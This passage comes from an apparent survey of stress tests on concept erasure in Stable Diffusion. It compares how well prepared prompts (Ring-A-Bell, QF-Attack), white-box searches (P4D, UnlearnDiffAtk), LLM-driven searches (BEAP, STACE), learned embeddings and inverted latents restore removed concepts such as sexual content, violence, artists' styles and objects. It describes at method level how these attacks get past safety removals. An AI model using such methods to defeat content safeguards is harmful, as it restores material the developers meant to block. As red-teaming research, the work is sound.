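Of the eight known failures, the prepared prompts found two, so their coverage is 25%, even if 60% of the prompts succeeded. The list of names found three, or 37.5%. Together they found five, or 62.5%, which is a good reason to use both.

Another tester then writes prompts in French that make the model generate a car and a bus again. This raises the number of known failures to ten, so the coverage of the prepared prompts falls to 20% and that of the list of names to 30%, although neither set has changed.

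The denominator of a coverage figure, the pool of known failures, can always grow, because nobody can try every prompt and each new search method may find failures that earlier ones missed. Its size also depends on how finely the testers divide the concept. If they split cars into taxis, vans and racing cars, one failure may become three. Some failures cannot be found with any prompt set. "Stress Testing Concept Erasure" describes a benchmark, M-ErasureBench, that also tries to bring concepts back through learned embeddings and latents recovered from images. Coverage figures are therefore comparable only when they use the same pool of failures and count them the same way.

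The overlap between two independent tests can give a rough estimate of how many failures remain unknown. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by checking how many animals they catch twice. Suppose test A finds 20 failures, test B finds 15, and 5 are the same. Test A found a third of B's failures, so it may have found a third of all failures, which would make 60 in total. The two tests found 30 different failures between them, so A covers 67% of the known failures but 33% of the estimated total. The estimate assumes that the tests are independent. Two searches that use the same text encoder will probably find many of the same easy failures, which would make the estimated total too low.

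## Controlled experiments on models with a concept removed

Researchers can run ordinary and prepared prompts on the same modified model, so that any difference in success rate comes from the prompts. They can also run one set of prepared prompts on two versions of a removal method to see which resists them better. Both designs need a comparison with the unmodified model.

### Ring-A-Bell's main experiment

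In their main experiment, from 2023, Hsu and colleagues used 95 starting prompts for sexual content and 250 for violence, along with the prompts prepared from them. They ran all of these on unmodified Stable Diffusion and under seven removal settings: ESD, three strengths of Safe Latent Diffusion, negative prompts, Concept Ablation and Forget-Me-Not. The table gives the success rates in percent, with Stable Diffusion's safety checker off so that they reflect the removal alone.

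| Model | Sexual content, starting prompts | Sexual content, prepared prompts | Violence, starting prompts | Violence, prepared prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 52.63 | 93.68 | 60.4 | 96.4 |
| ESD | 12.63 | 35.79 | 42.4 | 54.0 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (maximum) | 2.11 | 42.11 | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (strong) | 12.63 | 61.05 | 20.8 | 50.0 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (medium) | 30.53 | 91.58 | 34.0 | 76.4 |
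| Negative prompts | 4.21 | 34.74 | 28.0 | 80.0 |
| Concept Ablation | 58.95 | 89.47 | 62.0 | 97.6 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 37.89 | 68.42 | 50.4 | 79.6 |

The prepared prompts had a higher rate in all fourteen comparisons on modified models. The smallest gain, for violence under the maximum setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, was 8 images out of 250 and could easily be due to chance. The largest, for sexual content under the medium setting, was 58 images out of 95.

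These results are strong evidence that the removals were incomplete. ESD still produced sexual content for 34 of the 95 prepared prompts, and detector errors are unlikely to explain more than a few of those images. The effect of the preparation is harder to judge, because the unmodified model also produced sexual content more often, for 89 of the prepared prompts compared with 50 of the 95 starting prompts. The prepared prompts were evidently stronger requests for the concept, and that alone may be enough for them to succeed on a modified model.

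Suppose each prompt has a score for how strongly it pushes the image towards cars, and the unmodified model draws a car whenever the score exceeds 1. Half the starting prompts score 0.8 and half score 1.2, so 50% of them produce a car. A removal method then lowers every score by 1, and none of the starting prompts produces a car any more. Prepared prompts that originally scored 2.5 still produce a car every time on both models. Preparation has raised the success rate on the modified model from 0% to 100% without finding a weakness specific to the removal method, and an ordinary prompt about a traffic jam might have worked just as well.

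Dividing each rate by the unmodified model's rate on the same prompts roughly corrects for stronger requests. For Forget-Me-Not, the corrected rate is almost the same with both kinds of prompt, at 0.72 and 0.73 for sexual content and 0.83 both times for violence. Its higher rates are therefore about what stronger requests would produce. For ESD, the corrected rate rises from 0.24 to 0.38 for sexual content but falls from 0.70 to 0.56 for violence. The increase is clearest for negative prompts, from 0.08 to 0.37 for sexual content and from 0.46 to 0.83 for violence. However, the correction assumes that stronger requests raise both models' rates in proportion, which is not true in the example with cars. Plain prompts that named the concept would have been a better control, but the main experiment had none.

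Hsu and colleagues also used different versions of ESD for the two concepts, ESD-u with a strength η of 1 for sexual content and ESD-x with η = 3 for violence. ESD-x mainly breaks the link between a concept and the words the developer lists, and few I2P prompts contain those words. This may be why 42.4% of the starting prompts for violence still worked on ESD before any preparation.

The figure for sexual content on ESD, 35.79%, is probably somewhat too high because it is the best rate Hsu and colleagues report for a single configuration. They tried different lengths, strengths and numbers of prompt pairs on the same 95 starting prompts, and the next best rate was 31.58%. For violence, they did not use their best configuration, which had 20 prompt pairs, in the main experiment.

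For comparison, they also ran the targeted version of QF-Attack, which deletes part of what a prompt describes. To bring a concept back, they had it delete words with the opposite meaning. For cars, this would mean starting with "an empty street" and searching for five characters that cancel the word "empty". For sexual content, QF-Attack's rates stayed within 8 points of those for the starting prompts on every model. For violence, the rates stayed within 4 points except on ESD, where QF-Attack raised the rate from 42.4% to 56.0%, slightly more than Ring-A-Bell did.

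QF-Attack barely changed the rate on the unmodified model, from 60.4% to 62.0%, so a stronger request is unlikely to explain its gain on ESD. Ring-A-Bell did better than QF-Attack on all the other modified models, but it could replace the whole prompt with 16 or 77 tokens, while QF-Attack could only add five characters.

Hsu and colleagues show only sample images for harmless concepts. ESD no longer drew cars from the starting prompts but did from the prepared ones. ESD, Concept Ablation and Forget-Me-Not did the same with Van Gogh's style. These samples show that suitable prompts exist, but without success rates, readers can't tell how often the method finds one.

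### Starting from prompts that name the object

Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, ran a comparison that avoids much of this difficulty. Their target concepts were the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small images of animals and vehicles. They tested unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 and three removal methods: ESD, UCE and the adversarially trained Receler.

They used five plain prompts for each object. Four put "a photo of" or "a painting of" before the object's name, and the fifth was the name alone. With 30 seeds per prompt, this gave 150 images per class, or 1,500 per model. They then applied Ring-A-Bell to the same prompts, using its official configuration, and used GroundingDINO to check every image for the object. The table gives the success rates in percent, first for the plain prompts and then for the prepared ones.

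| Removed object | Unmodified | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 94.67 → 85.33 | 27.33 → 74.67 | 36.00 → 70.67 | 6.67 → 8.67 |
| Automobile | 98.67 → 95.56 | 59.33 → 95.56 | 44.00 → 72.67 | 50.67 → 78.89 |
| Bird | 92.67 → 94.67 | 10.00 → 69.33 | 3.33 → 30.00 | 2.67 → 4.00 |
| Cat | 96.00 → 95.56 | 31.33 → 52.14 | 9.33 → 14.67 | 6.67 → 0.00 |
| Deer | 99.33 → 100.00 | 16.67 → 50.00 | 7.33 → 9.33 | 5.33 → 0.00 |
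| Dog | 98.67 → 97.33 | 22.67 → 79.33 | 6.00 → 22.67 | 2.00 → 2.00 |
| Frog | 92.00 → 99.33 | 19.33 → 32.00 | 14.67 → 35.33 | 25.33 → 11.33 |
| Horse | 98.67 → 96.00 | 18.67 → 47.33 | 5.33 → 18.67 | 8.67 → 0.00 |
| Ship | 94.67 → 92.67 | 32.00 → 82.67 | 30.67 → 43.33 | 26.67 → 34.67 |
| Truck | 96.00 → 93.33 | 27.33 → 84.17 | 28.00 → 52.00 | 15.33 → 8.33 |
| Average | 96.14 → 94.98 | 26.47 → 66.72 | 18.47 → 36.93 | 15.00 → 14.79 |

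This is cleaner evidence than Ring-A-Bell's main experiment. The plain prompts asked for the object by name, and the unmodified model drew it almost every time, so the removal, not vague prompts, must explain why ESD drew an airplane for only 27% of them. The prepared prompts worked slightly less often on the unmodified model, at 85%, but produced airplanes in 75% of ESD's images. A tester who used only the object's name would have missed most of what ESD could still draw.

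On both ESD and UCE, the prepared prompts did better for all ten objects. If increases and decreases were equally likely, ten increases out of ten would happen about once in a thousand experiments.

The three methods also differed much more with prepared prompts. Their average rates were within 12 points of one another with plain prompts, so a developer might have chosen between them on speed or image quality. When the prompts were prepared, ESD's average was 30 points higher than UCE's and 52 points higher than Receler's.

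Weng and colleagues conclude that adversarial training effectively protects Receler against such prompts. This is true on average but not for automobiles, where the prompts' success rate against Receler rose from 51% to 79%. Large decreases for frogs, horses and trucks offset this rise in the average. The average for the nine objects other than automobiles fell from 11.0% to 7.7%.

Automobiles had the highest rate after every removal method, with both kinds of prompt. Weng and colleagues suggest that cars are harder to suppress because they vary so much in appearance. The detector may also have raised the rate by counting vans or trucks as automobiles, and checking a sample of the images by eye would show whether it did. The detector found no cats, deer or horses in the images that Receler made from prepared prompts, so false alarms for those classes can't have been common, at least on Receler's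 images.

The control on the unmodified model can barely detect whether a prompt makes a stronger request, because plain prompts already work 96% of the time there. In the example with cars, prompts with a force of 1.5 and of 2.5 would both succeed every time on the unmodified model, but only the stronger ones would still work after a removal that subtracts 1. Some of the gains on ESD and UCE may therefore still come from prompts that ask for the object more strongly. Airplanes are a partial exception, since the prepared prompts did worse than plain ones on the unmodified model. Repeating the object's name several times in an ordinary prompt would be a simple way to test this explanation.

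Ordinary synonyms might also have brought many of the objects back. In the tests by Amara and colleagues, which used other objects and a different detector, synonyms added about 26 points to the rates on both ESD and UCE. The prepared prompts of Weng and colleagues added 40 points on ESD and 18 on UCE. Some of these prompts may also have worked mainly because they contained a synonym such as "car" or "jet". The experiment shows that prepared prompts can reveal failures that the object's name misses, but it doesn't establish that they reveal more than synonyms would.

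The results are also less precise than the number of images suggests, because the 150 images for each class come from only five plain prompts that differ by a word or two. Some classes seem to have had fewer than 150 prepared images, since rates such as 95.56% and 52.14% are impossible with exactly 150. The consistent direction of the results across ten objects is therefore more convincing than the exact figure for any one object.

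### The same prompts on two versions of a method

In *A Concept is More Than a Word*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) kept the prepared prompts the same and changed the removal method. They argue that most methods remove a keyword, while people can express the same concept in many other ways. They propose Diversified Unlearning, which uses an existing method to train the model on the concept in a variety of contexts. (A different group, led by Minh Pham, worked with learned inputs in 2023.)

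With ESD, for example, a developer who wants to remove golf balls would normally train on the name alone. In the diversified version, the developer would use about 20 prompts, such as "a golf ball on a lawn" and "a golf ball in a glass case". Each is paired with a copy in which a neutral substitute replaces the golf ball, and the model learns to treat the two alike. Because the context stays the same, the training should affect golf balls but not lawns or glass cases.

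This did not work for UCE, because editing the weights for whole prompts damaged the contexts too. Pham and colleagues instead mix the vectors of the concept's name with those of a related phrase:

mixed vector = α · name + (1 − α) · related phrase

They set α to 0.999. If "golf ball" encodes to (4, 2) and "a ball" to (2, 2), the mixed vector is (3.998, 2), which is very close to the original. They argue that even a little mixing matters in a high-dimensional space. When they lowered α to 0.95, the model became much worse at drawing people it was supposed to keep.

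The robustness test used three sets of Ring-A-Bell prompts for sexual content, with 16, 38 and 77 tokens per prompt, on five removal methods and their diversified versions. The methods were UCE, ESD and three newer fine-tuning methods, AP, AGE and ACE. The results are consistent with 95 prompts per set. NudeNet scored all the images at four confidence thresholds. The table gives the success rates of the 16-token prompts in percent, first for the original method and then for the diversified version.

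| Method | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 49.47 → 27.37 | 41.05 → 22.11 | 15.79 → 14.74 | 4.21 → 3.16 |
| ESD | 71.58 → 40.00 | 61.05 → 29.47 | 46.32 → 20.00 | 18.95 → 5.26 |
| AP | 56.84 → 51.58 | 46.32 → 38.95 | 32.63 → 25.26 | 14.74 → 10.53 |
| AGE | 35.79 → 51.58 | 32.63 → 40.00 | 17.89 → 16.84 | 5.26 → 4.21 |
| ACE | 3.16 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 |

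ESD improved most. At a threshold of 0.5, the prompts' success rate against it fell from 66% to 37% with the 38-token set, from 66% to 22% with the longest set, and by about half with the 16-token set. UCE also improved with all three sets.

The diversified version of AGE did not consistently do better than the original, although the paper concludes overall that the diversified methods do. At thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5, its attack success rate was higher than the original's with all three sets of prompts. At 0.8 its rate was lower, which Pham and colleagues describe as better performance under stricter attack criteria. But the prompts and images were the same at every threshold, and only the rule for counting successes changed. With the 16-token prompts, the diversified version had one fewer successful image than the original at 0.8 (4 instead of 5), but 15 more at 0.3.

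Ordinary prompts would not have revealed this possible weakness in AGE. Pham and colleagues ran the 4,703 prompts of I2P and counted how often NudeNet detected an exposed body part. The diversified version of AGE had 244 detections, compared with 300 for the original method and 743 for the unmodified model. AP's detections fell by more than half, from 355 to 172, but the success rate of the 16-token prepared prompts against it fell only from 46% to 39%. A developer who relied only on I2P would therefore have overestimated how much the new training helped AP.

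It is less certain that the varied contexts caused the improvements. Pham and colleagues write that for sexual content they trained the cross-attention layers, whereas earlier work usually trained the other layers, and that they kept all other settings the same as in the original methods. If the original versions kept their usual layers, the two versions of ESD differed in both layers and training prompts, and the experiment cannot separate the effects. In another experiment, they used UCE to remove ten celebrities and mixed the names with random vectors instead of related phrases. The removal was about as strong, and the model was better at drawing other celebrities. So for UCE, slightly disturbing the name's encoding may be enough, even without meaningful context.

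They do not report how the prepared prompts performed on the unmodified model. Hsu and colleagues found success rates of 85% to 94% on that model for prompts of these three lengths, so the prompts probably work, but the detector settings were different. The missing baseline matters little for comparing two versions of the same method, because both received the same prompts and scoring, but it matters more for comparing results between papers. Prepared prompts of 16 tokens had a success rate of 35.79% on ESD in the 2023 experiment and 61.05% in this one at a threshold of 0.5, while Farashah and colleagues reported 26.17% for their Ring-A-Bell set. Each group made or obtained its own ESD model and used its own rule for counting images, so these figures don't show that ESD became weaker or stronger.

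### What a low success rate leaves open

These experiments can show that a removal failed on particular prompts, but a success rate near zero is much less conclusive. ACE is the best example, since the prepared prompts succeeded at most 3 times in 95 in any test of its original version. Even if the detector made no mistakes, this result would apply only to one concept and three sets of prompts made in the same way.

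ACE's results for other concepts show that developers can't use a low success rate for one concept to predict how well the same method will handle a longer list. Pham and colleagues had a vision-language model rate how closely the people in generated images resembled celebrities that the methods were supposed to have removed, and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. When ACE removed a single actor, the average rating was 0.48. When it removed ten celebrities at once, the rating was 29.45, the highest of the five original methods.

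A removal that withstands unreadable strings can still fail on a readable description. Pham and colleagues removed the video game character Mario from the models, then tested them with a prompt describing a short plumber with a moustache, a red hat and blue overalls, without naming him. They rated the images on the same kind of scale. The table gives the average ratings for the original methods and for the diversified version of ESD.

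| Method | Mario named in a simple prompt | Mario described without his name |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 9.63 | 77.25 |
| ESD | 9.75 | 48.50 |
| ESD, diversified | 0.50 | 59.13 |
| AP | 6.13 | 38.13 |
| AGE | 7.38 | 15.38 |
| ACE | 0.00 | 1.38 |

Diversified training made ESD better at suppressing Mario when a prompt named him but worse when a prompt only described him. All the training contexts contained his name, so ESD was never trained on descriptions alone. For sexual content, the same kind of training halved the success rate of 16-token prepared prompts against ESD. The concepts differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but a developer who saw only the result with prepared prompts could easily have mistaken it for a general improvement.

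The two tests differed most on Receler. After Receler had removed dogs, both the plain and the prepared prompts of Weng and colleagues produced a dog in only 2% of images, but embeddings learned on the Receler model produced one in 92%. The reference pictures used to learn the embeddings may explain some of the 92%, but the gap is so large that the 2% is no evidence that Receler had removed the model's ability to draw dogs.

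## Comparisons with tests that use the model itself

When prepared prompts fail to bring back a concept, the model may have lost it, or the prompts may have missed it. Researchers can investigate by also running tests that use the model itself, then counting the cases where these tests bring back the concept and the prepared prompts did not.

These tests need different kinds of access:

- P4D needs the weights of the model under test and of an unmodified model.
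- UnlearnDiffAtk, which Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023) introduced in *To Generate or Not?*, needs the weights of the model under test and a picture of the target concept.
- BEAP, the method of Komaei Koma and colleagues, needs only the images that the model returns.
- Learned embeddings need example pictures, the weights of the modified or the original model, and a way to enter vectors instead of words.
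- Inverted latents need a reference picture, the weights of one of those two models, and control over the noise from which generation starts.

### What knowledge of the model adds

Ring-A-Bell searches for a prompt whose encoding lies near a calculated target, but it doesn't check whether the modified denoiser still responds to encodings in that area. The model-specific objective that Hsu and colleagues derived in the same paper measures the modified model's response directly. It starts from an image of the concept that the unmodified model makes from an ordinary prompt. At each denoising step, it compares the noise that the unmodified model predicts for that prompt with the noise that the modified model predicts for a candidate input. The best candidate has the smallest total difference over all the steps. If the two predictions agreed at every step, the modified model would produce the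 same image as the unmodified one.

Suppose the unmodified model predicts 0.30 for one entry in the grid when the prompt asks for a golf ball. The modified model predicts 0.10 with candidate prompt A and 0.28 with candidate prompt B. The removal has stopped A from working, which can't be detected from the text encoder alone, so B is more likely to produce a golf ball even if A's encoding is closer to Ring-A-Bell's goal.

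Hsu and colleagues describe P4D as a special case of their objective, one that compares predictions at a single sampled step instead of at every step. UnlearnDiffAtk saves time by using a picture of the concept in place of the unmodified model. For prompts about Van Gogh's style, Zhang and colleagues report that it takes an average of 38.9 minutes per prompt on one GPU, compared with 50.8 for P4D. Testing four models with 50 prompts each would still take UnlearnDiffAtk about 130 hours.

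### White-box results for Van Gogh's style and for objects

Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on models that were supposed to have lost Van Gogh's style. They used 50 prompts that asked for his style and let the search add only three tokens to each. An image counted as a success if a classifier ranked his style first among 129 styles. Xiang and colleagues used the same rule in their test of Ring-A-Bell, and the two papers have identical rates for plain prompts on the three models below, so it is reasonable to compare their results. The table gives success rates in percent.

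| Removal method | Plain prompts | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2 | 6 | 30 | 32 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 10 | 6 | 54 | 56 |
| Concept Ablation | 12 | 14 | 68 | 77 |

(A share of exactly 50 prompts can't be 77%, so that figure may be a misprint.)

A tester using only prepared prompts would have concluded that all three methods had largely removed the style. The white-box tests brought it back five to nine times as often as the prepared prompts did, although they could change far less of the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues also accepted images in which Van Gogh's style ranked second or third, UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate on ESD was 76%, but plain prompts alone reached 16% under that rule.

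The pattern was similar for objects, for which Zhang and colleagues did not test prepared prompts. After ESD, UnlearnDiffAtk raised the rate from 14% to 60% for churches, from 4% to 54% for parachutes and from 2% to 24% for garbage trucks. After Forget-Me-Not, the attack's rates were 96% to 100% for all four objects tested.

White-box access doesn't guarantee a better result, so a failed white-box search doesn't prove removal either. Han and colleagues had no success with the same kind of search for Van Gogh's style on ESD, and P4D did worse than Ring-A-Bell for sexual content when Hsu and colleagues scored both by the four-label rule. Different settings and different copies of ESD may explain some of these results.

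### Four kinds of prompt on five removal methods

The broadest direct comparison comes from Komaei Koma and colleagues. They took the 200 prompts in I2P with the highest shares of sexual images and ran them, unaltered, on five modified versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then used the same prompts as starting points for Ring-A-Bell (with 16 tokens), UnlearnDiffAtk and BEAP. BEAP's search did not use the detector, OpenNSFW2. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three runs. The averages for the first two kinds of prompt are calculated from the rates above them.

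| Removal method | Starting prompts | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | BEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 6 | 32 | 60 | 99 |
| ESD | 46 | 55 | 61 | 95 |
| MACE | 12 | 2 | 22 | 97 |
| SPM | 46 | 60 | 68 | 99 |
| Receler | 26 | 61 | 70 | 99 |
| Average | 27.2 | 42.0 | 56.2 | 97.8 |

These averages imply that Ring-A-Bell's prepared prompts missed at least a quarter of UnlearnDiffAtk's successes and at least 57% of BEAP's. These minimums assume that every starting prompt that worked with Ring-A-Bell also worked with the other methods. The true shares are higher if the successes overlap less. The paper doesn't give results for individual prompts, so the exact shares can't be calculated.

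The failures of ESD and SPM provide little evidence about hidden knowledge. The starting prompts had a success rate of 50% on the unmodified model and 46% after either method was applied, so by this detector the two methods had removed almost nothing. Hsu and colleagues had found a much larger effect from ESD. The results for UCE, MACE and Receler are more informative.

On MACE, the prepared prompts succeeded 2% of the time (4 prompts), compared with 12% (24 prompts) for the prompts they were made from. The cause is probably MACE rather than the prepared prompts, since Ring-A-Bell doesn't tailor them to a model and they worked 60% of the time on SPM. MACE retrains the matrices that turn a prompt's encoding into keys and values, so it may be most effective on encodings that point clearly towards the concept, and Ring-A-Bell moves prompts in that direction. An innocuous-looking I2P prompt may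 lead the model to produce the concept in some other way. A tester with only the prepared prompts would have judged MACE's removal nearly perfect, but BEAP succeeded with 97% of the starting prompts.

### One image or a hundred

BEAP leads partly because it makes more attempts. A language model writes ten candidate prompts per round for up to ten rounds, so each starting prompt can use up to 100 images, though the average was about 32. Komaei Koma and colleagues don't state how many images they allowed for Ring-A-Bell or UnlearnDiffAtk. Ring-A-Bell usually generates one image per prepared prompt.

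Extra attempts already raised Hsu and colleagues' best-of-three scores, and with 100 attempts the effect can be very large. If each image had a 2% chance of showing the concept, which is Ring-A-Bell's rate on MACE, at least one of 100 independent images would show it 87% of the time. A detector that wrongly flags 2% of images would likewise flag at least one in 87% of the searches that run to 100 attempts, if any image in a search can count as a success.

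Komaei Koma and colleagues varied the number of candidates per round. Reducing it from ten to five lowered the success rate from 95% to 63% on UCE and from 97% to 88% on Receler. Increasing it from ten to fifteen also lowered the rate on UCE, to 77%, which they attribute to redundant and unfocused paraphrases. The success rate therefore depends on the quality of the candidates as well as the number of attempts.

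BEAP's results also show that a concept vector contributes little when feedback from the model is available. The vector supplies 20 related words as hints, but the final prompts contained between one and two of them on average. Without the hints, the average success rate was still 94.6%, and the rate on ESD rose from 95% to 99%. Hints from a different version of CLIP worked about as well as those from the version in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Most of BEAP's success therefore comes from writing, checking and revising prompts, which a tester cannot do with prompts fixed in advance.

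The unequal budgets affect the ranking of the tests more than the conclusions about the models. If a person confirms that an image shows the removed concept, the model can still produce that concept, even if the test had to generate 99 other images first.

### Golf balls, and why Receler looks different in different tests

In a smaller experiment, Komaei Koma and colleagues removed the concept of golf balls with UCE and Receler. They had a language model write 50 prompts containing the words "golf ball" and used an image classifier to detect golf balls in the images. On the unmodified model, 98% of the prompts produced a golf ball.

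UCE hardly worked. The plain prompts still succeeded 88% of the time, the prepared prompts 94% and BEAP 100%. This is surprising because Gandikota and colleagues measured a rate of 0.8% for golf balls after UCE. The longer prompts may explain the difference, or the edit may have gone wrong.

On Receler, none of the plain prompts produced a golf ball. The prepared prompts succeeded 8% of the time (4 of 50), and BEAP 92% of the time. The prepared prompts did make the model draw golf balls on UCE, so their low rate on Receler must come mainly from the removal. Yet Receler had not removed the ability to draw golf balls, since BEAP could still produce them with readable descriptions that avoided the object's name. BEAP's successful searches took about five rounds on average, compared with just over one on UCE.

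Receler's result on golf balls is consistent with its earlier results on the ten classes of Weng and colleagues, where prepared prompts made no difference on average. But for sexual content, prepared prompts raised Receler's rate from 26% to 61%. A developer who had tested only objects might have concluded that Receler's adversarial training protects it against prepared prompts in general.

One possible explanation is that sexual content is a broader concept than a golf ball, so training has to cover more wordings and subjects. Another is that the original prompts differed. The object prompts named the object, which Receler was trained to suppress, while I2P prompts seldom name sexual content directly. Part of the increase could therefore come from Ring-A-Bell making the requests stronger, but the paper has no Ring-A-Bell results for the unmodified model, which would help to check this.

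### When image quality and readable prompts matter

Komaei Koma and colleagues also report a stricter success rate, which counts an image only if it contains the concept, scores at least 0.4 on a measure of visual quality and scores at least 0.3 on ImageReward, a measure of how well the image matches the starting prompt. For sexual content, Ring-A-Bell's rate was zero on all five modified models. The average rates were 8.6% for the unaltered starting prompts, 18.8% for UnlearnDiffAtk and 53.2% for BEAP.

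The thresholds are demanding, since only 17% of the unmodified model's images met them. They also favour BEAP, which receives both scores as feedback during its search. Komaei Koma and colleagues acknowledge this and say the two scores are not an independent evaluation. Ring-A-Bell gets no comparable feedback and replaces the starting prompt entirely, so its images unsurprisingly match that prompt poorly. Their ImageReward averaged between 0.13 and 0.17 on the five models.

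Despite the zero, Ring-A-Bell does not always produce poor images. In the golf-ball experiment on UCE, 48% of its images met the stricter criterion, close to the 54% for plain prompts. On Receler it was 2%, or one image. Unlike in the experiment that gave the zero, the starting prompts here already asked for golf balls, so bringing one back improved the match.

A strict quality criterion can make a removal method look more successful because it damages image quality. BEAP brought sexual content back for 99% of the starting prompts on UCE, but only 28% passed the stricter test. UCE's images were already poor, averaging 0.30 for visual quality on the starting prompts, compared with 0.45 for the unmodified model. UCE would look like the most successful of the five removals if judged by the stricter rate alone.

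BEAP's prompts were more readable than Ring-A-Bell's by two automatic measures. A gibberish detector flagged all of Ring-A-Bell's prompts but only 26% of BEAP's. It is a crude measure, since it also flagged 51% of the original I2P prompts, which real people had typed. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, is more informative. It averaged 4,736 for Ring-A-Bell, 569 for BEAP and 505 for the I2P prompts.

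Prompt readability and image quality matter little when testing whether a model has kept a concept. If an unreadable prompt produces a blurred golf ball, the model can still generate golf balls. Image quality is relevant mainly because detectors and people may misjudge a distorted picture.

Both criteria matter more to someone judging realistic misuse. An ordinary user is unlikely to type a string of word fragments by accident, though somebody could copy one from a published list. A person who wants a convincing imitation of a painter's work gains little from a smeared image, even if a classifier recognises it. BEAP's readable prompts are therefore better evidence about realistic misuse than Ring-A-Bell's, provided the tester also reports how many attempts the prompts took.

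### Embeddings and latents

Some tests avoid the limits of words by giving the model a learned vector. In 2023, Pham and colleagues tested this on the ten everyday objects from the ESD and UCE papers. When the prompt used the object's name, a classifier recognised the object in an average of 0.2% of ESD's images and 2.9% of UCE's. With a vector learned on the modified model, the averages were 60.1% and 59.4%. Golf balls were among the harder objects to bring back, at 28.6% on ESD and 18.6% on UCE.

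Weng and colleagues compared more kinds of input on the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They used embeddings from both the modified model and the original, as well as inverted latents. To obtain an inverted latent, a program runs the denoising process backwards from a picture to the noise that would regenerate it. The table gives the average rates in percent, with the two kinds of text prompt for comparison.

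| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompts | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Prepared prompts | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Embedding from the original model | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| The same, with noise added to the reference picture | 74.0 | 54.2 | 15.1 |
| Embedding from the modified model | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Latent from the original model, empty prompt | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |
| Latent from the modified model, empty prompt | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |

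Embeddings from the original model did no better than prepared prompts, and on ESD they did much worse. Adding a little noise to the reference pictures made these embeddings more effective on ESD and UCE, perhaps because it moved them further from the object's name, but it barely helped on Receler. Embeddings from the modified model succeeded far more often on all three. So using a vector instead of words was not enough by itself, and learning that vector on the model under test made the largest difference.

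Besides their experiment with handwritten digits, Pham and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to test whether a learned embedding can introduce a concept that the model lacks. Learned embeddings worked significantly worse for concepts that the model had probably not seen in training than for familiar ones. An embedding can therefore help somewhat in producing a missing concept, but the high rates for airplanes and dogs are good evidence that the models had kept those concepts.

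Inverted latents are weaker evidence. Weng and colleagues say that an inverted latent preserves information about the concept, and they tested no model that had never learned the objects. If the latent contains the outline of an airplane, the model may need only a general ability to complete images. The rates on UCE also suggest that latents partly bypass the removal. UCE edits only the matrices that process text, so with an empty prompt it probably behaves much like the original model. This would explain why the latents from the two models worked almost equally well on it.

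Another experiment by Weng and colleagues suggests that much of the object came from the latent. At an early step of generation, they found the part of the latent associated with the object and replaced it with fresh noise. With latents from the modified model and an empty prompt, this reduced the rate from 92.9% to 35.1% on ESD and from 94.4% to 42.2% on Receler. They propose the procedure as a defence.

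The high rates are still a practical problem for developers who offer image editing, because their users supply pictures as well as words. A tester who wants to know what the model has kept should give more weight to the embeddings.

### Tests that language models design

The newest comparison comes from *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents*, published in July 2026. It presents STACE, a system in which several language-model agents read summaries of earlier research, propose a way to test a model, write the code, judge the images and use the results to plan the next test. STACE has to run its own code on a copy of the model, and its tests are not limited to prompts.

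The researchers argue that static tests, such as fixed lists of prompts, can overestimate how robust a removal is. They cite Zhang and colleagues, whose searches found many failures that plain prompts had missed. The researchers' own experiments don't test the claim directly, because they include no established list such as I2P.

The STACE paper compares STACE with Ring-A-Bell, which it calls "Ring-the-bell". It groups Ring-A-Bell with methods that use language models and refine their tests step by step. But Ring-A-Bell's prompts are fixed before they reach the model, so the comparison is between prepared prompts and a test that adapts.

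The researchers used ESD to remove ten concepts, one at a time, and generated 100 images per concept with each method. STACE tried ten test ideas per concept and generated ten images for each. A vision-language model judged most of the images, and NudeNet judged those for sexual content. The table gives the percentage of images that showed the removed concept.

| Removed concept | Ring-A-Bell | STACE |
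|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 76 | 80 |
| Bird | 92 | 92 |
| Dog | 90 | 60 |
| Andy Warhol's style | 30 | 40 |
| Pablo Picasso's style | 4 | 25 |
| Van Gogh's style | 56 | 90 |
| Mickey Mouse | 1 | 20 |
| Superman | 2 | 17 |
| Sexual content | 84 | 67 |
| Violence | 54 | 20 |

STACE averaged 51.1%. The paper reports an average of 45.9% for Ring-A-Bell, but the ten Ring-A-Bell rates in its table average 48.9%, so the gap is about 2 points instead of 5. This is no evidence that STACE is better overall, because the two methods differ widely on individual concepts, in both directions.

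Which method found more failures depended on the concept. On Mickey Mouse and Superman, the prepared prompts produced three successful images out of 200, while STACE produced 37. A developer using only the prepared prompts could have concluded that both characters had been thoroughly removed. Prepared prompts did better on dogs, sexual content and violence, so using STACE alone would have underestimated those failures. Unlike the comparison with BEAP, this experiment gave both methods the same number of images, but it did not count the text encodings or language model calls used to produce them.

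ESD was also applied fairly lightly here, for 200 training epochs. At that setting, 68% of STACE's test ideas led to at least one image of the removed concept. The share fell to 39% with ESD at 500 epochs and to 34% with MACE, and STACE never produced an image of Superman after MACE removed that concept. The paper reports no Ring-A-Bell results for these stronger removals, so it is unknown whether prepared prompts would have done as well as STACE on them.

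## How prepared prompts are used in research and on deployed services

Hsu and colleagues published Ring-A-Bell as a procedure in which a tester picks a concept, writes pairs of prompts and runs a search. Several later groups have instead used a fixed list of finished prompts as a benchmark, like the earlier I2P. They run the prompts on their own removal method and on older ones, then report the success rates under the name "Ring-A-Bell".

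### RECE, an early case

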